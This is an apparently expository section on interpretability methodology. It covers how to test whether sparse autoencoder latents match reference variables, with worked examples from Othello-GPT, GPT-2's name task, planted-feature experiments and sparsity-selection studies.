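### Can a linear probe read the variable?

Researchers should begin by training a linear probe for the reference variable, at the same layer and token as the dictionary. In a standard SAE, a latent fires when a weighted sum of the activation's entries exceeds a threshold, so each latent is itself a linear probe, trained without labels. If the best linear probe cannot separate two sets of inputs, no single latent can. This limit is slightly looser in designs that keep only the k largest latents, because whether a latent fires also depends on how large the other latents are.

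If a probe recovers a variable no better than simple inputs would allow, as with disc colours in Othello, a low score is not evidence against the dictionary. The network may lack the variable, store a related one, or store it non-linearly. Researchers have to find out which of these is true before they can score the dictionary.

A successful probe is weaker evidence than it looks. In a 2024 forum post, Sam Marks reported that linear probes can often read the exclusive-or of two features from a language model's activations, even when the model has no obvious reason to combine them. Disc colour is an exclusive-or of this kind, since it depends on whether ownership (m) and turn (s) agree. One neuron is enough to make it readable. If m and s are each +1 or −1, a neuron that computes ReLU(m + s) outputs 2 when both are +1 and 0 otherwise, so

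m × s = 2 ReLU(m + s) − m − s − 1.

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's components, so it could read colour perfectly from a network in which one neuron happens to respond to ownership and turn together, even if no later layer uses colour. In Othello-GPT the colour probe failed, which showed researchers that colour was the wrong label. In a larger model the same probe might have succeeded, and they would have had no warning that the label was wrong.

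### Does editing the variable change the output, and does a rival do better?

If the variable is readable, the next step is to edit it and check the output. The edit is most informative when two candidate lists predict different outputs. For example, copying the result of a calendar question into an addition prompt can distinguish rotation from ordinary addition, which edits to the circle of months can't do.

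If edits to the listed variable work and edits to the rival do not, the reference is sound for that layer, and a low score is then evidence against the dictionary. If edits to the rival work better, researchers should replace the reference and score the same dictionary again. If both work equally well, researchers should credit the dictionary for matching either variable.

The results are hardest to interpret when neither edit works. The network may not use either variable, it may have finished using them by that layer, or it may hold a second copy elsewhere. Researchers can't judge the dictionary in any of these cases, so they should repeat the edits at another layer or edit several layers at once.

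### A reference that researchers checked first

Makelov and colleagues went through these steps before they scored any SAE. They described their sentences about Mary and John by the name that occurs once (the answer), the repeated name and the order of the two. For each value v of one of these attributes, they computed a vector

u(v) = average activation when the attribute is v − average activation overall.

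An activation is then approximately the overall average plus three such vectors, one for each attribute. The researchers computed these vectors for 26 attention heads that earlier work had linked to the task. They used 20,000 prompts to compute the vectors and another 5,000 to check them.

A list of variables that cannot be read linearly fails at this stage. Makelov and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the vectors for an attribute shrink to zero if a linear classifier cannot predict the attribute better than a constant guess. Disc colour is an example in a network that stores only ownership and turn. Half of all black discs are "mine" on Black's turn and half are "theirs" on White's turn, so averaging over them cancels both variables. The same happens for white discs. The vectors for black and white would both be zero, and a dictionary built from them could not be used to edit anything.

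After testing whether the model could do the task with the reconstruction â of each activation a, the researchers also replaced a with

average activation + (a − â),

which keeps only what the reconstruction missed. If the model can still do the task with these leftovers, the list has omitted something important. When they changed an attribute by subtracting one vector and adding another, the model's next word matched the result of copying in activations from a real prompt with the new attribute more than 80% of the time. For the repeated name, the figure means little in several places, because the model's answer often matched without any edit.

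#### Other lists for the same sentences

Makelov and colleagues also tried a "coupled" list, which combines each name with the order. It has separate entries for "Mary is the answer and comes first" and "Mary is the answer and comes second". This list can imitate the original one exactly, by adding half of the order vector to each of the two names:

(Mary + ½ order) + (John + ½ order) = Mary + John + order.

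In GPT-2, the two lists gave nearly identical reconstructions, and the coupled entries contained the order vector much as this equation predicts. The model's behaviour therefore gives little reason to prefer one list to the other, but their single-latent scores would differ. For example, if both orders were equally common, a latent for "Mary is the answer and comes first" would have an F1 of 0.67 against "Mary is the answer".

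Another natural list, which described each sentence by its first, second and third names, did fail, even though those names together determine everything in the original list. This is probably because the order depends on whether the first and third names match. With three or more possible names, no sum of separate terms for the three positions can express that match. So a list can contain all the right information and still be the wrong reference for a dictionary that adds up directions.

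The paper describes two further dictionaries that would be useful but would score badly on some measures. One represents a name as a large gender vector plus a small correction for the individual name. The latent for the correction would fire on exactly the right name, but if the two vectors were perpendicular, with lengths 2 and 1, its cosine similarity with the full name vector would be 1/√5, or about 0.45. The other dictionary arranges the names in a loop, with one latent for each neighbouring pair, so every name activates two latents. If the names were equally common, each latent's F1 against a single name would be 0.67, although the two active latents together identify the name.

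This is why Makelov and colleagues used an editing test that does not depend on what the latents mean. It takes the activations from two prompts that differ in one attribute, then searches for a few latents to remove from the first and a few to add from the second that bring the two activations as close together as possible. In a separate test of meaning, they compared latents with combinations of attributes, such as a name in a particular position or a set of up to ten names.

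The SAEs did much worse than the checked list. SAEs trained on sentences from the task could change the order with edits to two to six latents, but could change the answer's name only slightly. SAEs trained on ordinary web text often needed edits to 32 or more latents, which sometimes replaced nearly the whole reconstruction. These web-text SAEs performed about as well as SAEs trained on the task sentences with their directions frozen at random values.

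A wrong list can't easily explain this gap, since the supervised dictionary could make the same edits by swapping just one vector for another. But the researchers did not tune their SAEs exhaustively, so better training might narrow the gap.

### Do small groups of latents recover it?

Once an intervention has shown that the network uses the reference variable, researchers can test whether several latents together encode it even though no single latent does. If so, the dictionary has kept the variable but split it across latents, as the Othello SAEs did with the board.

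The group's score needs its own baseline, because even random latents are more useful in groups. Korznikov and colleagues trained classifiers on the one or five latents that best predicted a concept in Gemma-2-2B. For one SAE design, accuracy rose from 0.72 with one latent to 0.85 with five. When the directions were frozen at random values, it rose from 0.69 to 0.80, so most of the improvement from using five latents did not depend on learning the right directions. Across the models and layers they tested, the best frozen baseline scored 3% to 8% below the trained SAE with five latents. For the Othello boards, by contrast, groups of latents from an SAE trained on an untrained network recovered almost nothing.

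Even when a group of latents recovers the variable, the split may be an artifact of the dictionary. Makelov and colleagues found that, in one of GPT-2's attention heads, SAEs split the order of the names, which has only two values, into ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small set of sentences with no clear theme. The latents were more alike across training runs and datasets than chance would predict, so random variation in training does not fully explain the split.

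The training objective can lead an SAE to split a variable that the network stores as a single distinction. In a simple artificial case, the researchers drew activations from two round clouds of points, one for each value of a two-valued feature. They showed that an SAE with enough randomly placed latents can reach a lower total loss than the ideal SAE with one latent per cloud, for any weight on the sparsity penalty and even with unlimited data. The researchers do not call every such split a failure, because the two-valued variable may not belong to the most economical description of the activations.

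If a variable is readable and used, but no small group of latents recovers it, the dictionary has failed. For example, the same attention head's queries (the vectors it uses to decide which earlier words to attend to) contain both the repeated name and the name that occurs once. Removing either name changed the difference between the model's scores for the two names, normally 3.3, by about 0.5. SAEs of many sizes and sparsity levels consistently found latents for the name that occurs once, but few for the repeated name. Editing up to six latents of any kind also failed to change the repeated name.

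Makelov and colleagues call this feature occlusion. The vectors for the repeated name were slightly shorter, and the researchers suspected that the SAE was using its latents for the longer vectors instead. To test this, they subtracted part of the longer vectors from the activations and trained new SAEs. The more they subtracted, the more repeated names the SAEs found. The repeated name had been in the original activations, but the SAE had missed it because the slightly longer vectors were there too.

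### Does the verdict hold at other layers, seeds and sparsity levels?

A dictionary can fail at one setting and succeed at another, so researchers should repeat the comparison at several settings before drawing a conclusion. Comparing scores across layers also tests the reference. If the reference is right and the dictionary is sound, scores should be highest in the layers where edits to the variable have the intended effect. The Othello evidence is mixed. Huben found more single-square latents in the early middle layers, whereas Karvonen and colleagues got their best scores from layer 6.

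Repeating the training with different random seeds shows how large a difference could arise by chance. In Korznikov and colleagues' single-latent test, the trained SAE's accuracy was 0.029 higher than the best frozen baseline's, but it had a standard deviation of 0.026 across three seeds. A researcher who ran each only once could easily have found a much larger gap or none.

The sparsity setting deserves the closest attention, because the wrong value can affect every latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this in *Sparse but Wrong* with activations generated from 50 perpendicular directions, about 11 of which were active at once. An SAE with an average of 11 active latents learned the true directions. When the average was five, every latent mixed several features, but when it was 18, many latents were still correct.

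The mixing reduces the reconstruction error. Suppose activations contain feature f alone on a quarter of inputs, feature g alone on another quarter, and both on the remaining half. Each feature has strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular. If an SAE can use only one latent at a time, the correct dictionary misses one feature whenever both are present, so its average squared error is 0.5.

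Now tilt the latent for g until it points along 0.8g + 0.6f. When g occurs alone, the error is 0.36. When both occur, it is only 0.04. The average over all inputs is

0.36/4 + 0.04/2 = 0.11.

The tilted latent still fires exactly when g is present, so its F1 against g is 1. Only comparing directions, or making an edit, would reveal the part of f mixed into it.

In the 50-feature experiment, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73 with five active latents, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary restricted to the same number. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error when too few latents may fire, so training that starts there will move away from it. They saw this in a smaller experiment with five features, where each latent picked up a positive amount of any feature that tended to occur with its own and a negative amount of any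 that tended to be absent when its own was present. On plots of reconstruction against sparsity, which researchers commonly use to compare SAEs, the correct dictionary would rank below the mixed one.

Raising the number of active latents later in training did not fully correct the wrong directions. SAEs that started with two active latents and ended with 11 still had many wrong directions, while those that started with 20 and ended with 11 learned the correct ones.

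For a real network, nobody knows the right number of active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring the average similarity between pairs of latent directions, because mixing features makes the directions more alike. In their artificial data, the similarity was lowest at the true number. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when fewer than about 200 latents were active, and concept classifiers also worked best near 200. Many published SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents. In real models, the similarity can be flat over a wide range, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out clearly wrong settings.

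The measure also assumes that features are nearly perpendicular. When latents cover a circle of weekdays, neighbouring latents point in similar directions, so a dictionary could raise the average similarity by describing the circle correctly.

A wrong reference can also affect the choice of sparsity. Huben judged his Othello SAE sparse enough partly because his own list implied 64 active features per position. If the network stores combinations of squares, the right number could be quite different. Researchers should try a range of sparsity settings instead of calculating one from the list they want to test. If the score stays low across the range, a poor setting is less likely to be the cause.

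### Failures that no reference can explain

Planted features provide a control because the experimenters know their list is correct. Korznikov and colleagues ran a simpler version of their artificial test in which all 3,200 features were equally common and independent of each other. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and set it to have 20 active, the same as the average number of features present.

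Three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs, recovered three of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth, which keeps exactly 20 latents on every input, recovered 99.9%. The activations, the feature list and the scoring were the same for all four, so the difference must come from the SAE's design and training. The features were independent, so the failures can't be due to correlations between features, which cause the mixing in *Sparse but Wrong*.

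In the harder version, where some features were much rarer than others, all four designs found the common features and missed the rare ones. Even the successful design missed more than half of the features. The list of features can't be the cause here, though a researcher who saw such results on a real network might reasonably suspect it.

The successful design lost its advantage on real activations, where the gap between its trained and frozen versions was about the same as for other designs. This could mean it suits the artificial data unusually well. The frozen baselines also show that training helps. In 30 comparisons of trained and frozen SAEs, the trained SAE was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at predicting concepts from one latent in 21, and at editing in 20. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training frozen baselines alongside any new SAE and comparing the two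 on each measure separately.

Even planted features can produce an unfair score if the activations do not preserve them. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified SAE whose encoder and decoder share weights and which has no sparsity penalty or constant terms. They prove that this SAE recovers the original features when they are so rare that hardly any two occur together. Otherwise, it can shrink some features and lose others.

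In one of the paper's examples, two features point in opposite directions along the same axis, with strengths of 1.0 and 0.8. The activation along that axis is 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the SAE reports strengths of 0.2 and 0. The paper counts this as a failure to recover the features. But strengths of 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation, so no method could recover the original strengths from that activation.

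The other example places three features 120 degrees apart, with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE assigns them strengths of 0.3, 0 and 0. The original strengths are again unrecoverable, because adding the same amount to all three leaves the activation unchanged. However, strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would reproduce the activation exactly, and the SAE missed the 0.2. Part of the error therefore comes from how the features were combined and part from the SAE. A probe trained on the planted labels would help separate the two, which is a reason to start with a probe even when the list is certainly correct.

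### When "the network uses other features" becomes an excuse

A defender of SAEs could answer almost any bad result by saying that the network uses other features. Rejecting one list of candidate features never rules out the next, and the defender can always blame a failed edit on the wrong layer or a second copy of the feature. If researchers accept this answer without conditions, no result on a real network could count against a dictionary.

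The claim that a network uses other features becomes testable when someone names those features and says what they predict before collecting the evidence that will decide the question. Nanda found ownership by examining neurons after the colour probes had failed, but the edits that followed still tested it, because they could have failed and didn't. Trying many lists of features until one fits is much weaker evidence. If each wrong list has a 1% chance of passing by luck, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent wrong lists passes.

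The new list must also pass an intervention, for the same reason as the original list. It should raise the trained dictionary's score by more than it raises the score of a frozen dictionary with the same number of latents. Otherwise the new list may just be easier to match.

The form of the features needs limits too. Researchers connect a list of features to a network with a map from activations to variables, and a flexible enough map can connect almost any list to the network. For example, a network might store ownership m and turn s. We can also describe its activations by turn and colour, where colour is c = m × s, and we can convert back because m = c × s. To edit the colour, we calculate c, reverse its sign and convert back. This reverses m, and the network changes its move exactly as the colour list predicts. With this map, colour passes the intervention test as well as ownership does.

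*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, researchers can align any network with any algorithm if the map between them may be any reversible function. The paper reports perfect intervention scores for GPT-2's name task even on randomly initialised language models, which cannot do the task. A successful edit is therefore evidence for a list only if the map is restricted. In Othello, adding one fixed vector changes a disc's owner on every board, whereas an edit to its colour has to take the turn into account. This difference is the evidence for ownership, and it disappears if we allow any reversible map.

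A map restricted to directions would miss variables stored in another form, and some networks may store them that way. The smallest recurrent networks are the best candidates so far. Researchers who want to allow a more complicated form should specify it before the test, keep the number of learned parameters small, and check that the same map fails on an untrained network.

In Othello, one possible excuse, that the network uses combinations of squares, partly meets these conditions. The rules of the game fix the combinations in advance, and switching off neurons that detect them changes the network's predictions as expected in most layers. But the latents have not yet been shown to match combinations that the network writes into its activations. Another excuse, Zhang's suggestion that the unexplained latents correspond to properties missing from the list, does not yet meet the conditions,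 because nobody has named most of those properties.

### The cases compared

The table applies the tests to the main cases. For cases in which researchers trained no dictionary, the last column gives the conclusion that a low score would justify.

| Case | Reference expected | Variable found | Evidence of use | Verdict on the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, disc colours | Black, white, empty | Mine, theirs, empty | One fixed vector changes a disc's owner on either player's turn | None trained for this comparison; a low score would be a false failure |
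| Othello, single squares | One latent for each square and state | Ownership, along with flips and patterns of several squares | Edits to ownership and flips; switching off pattern neurons | Keeps most of the board but divides it among latents; unclear how much of the division is the network's |
| Weekday that the model has read | Position on a line or a continuous ring | Probably seven states arranged in a circle | Edits within the circle's plane change the day but not the hour | One latent per day is acceptable; a low score against a line would be a false failure |
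| Calendar sum at Llama's layer 18 | Position on a 12-month circle | Ordinary sum, on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 | Results transfer between calendar questions and addition | None trained; a low score against months would be a false failure |
| Tokens in the smallest recurrent networks | A separate subspace for each position | Probably magnitude for each position | Magnitude edits work where subspace edits fail | None trained; thresholded scores would be misleading |
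| Names in one GPT-2 attention head | The two names and their order | The same attributes, although a coupled list fits equally well | Removing either name changes the answer's score | Fails on the repeated name; splits the order into many latents |
| Planted features | The planted directions | The same directions | None needed, as the test concerns only the contents of the activations | Fails for several designs, and for too few active latents |
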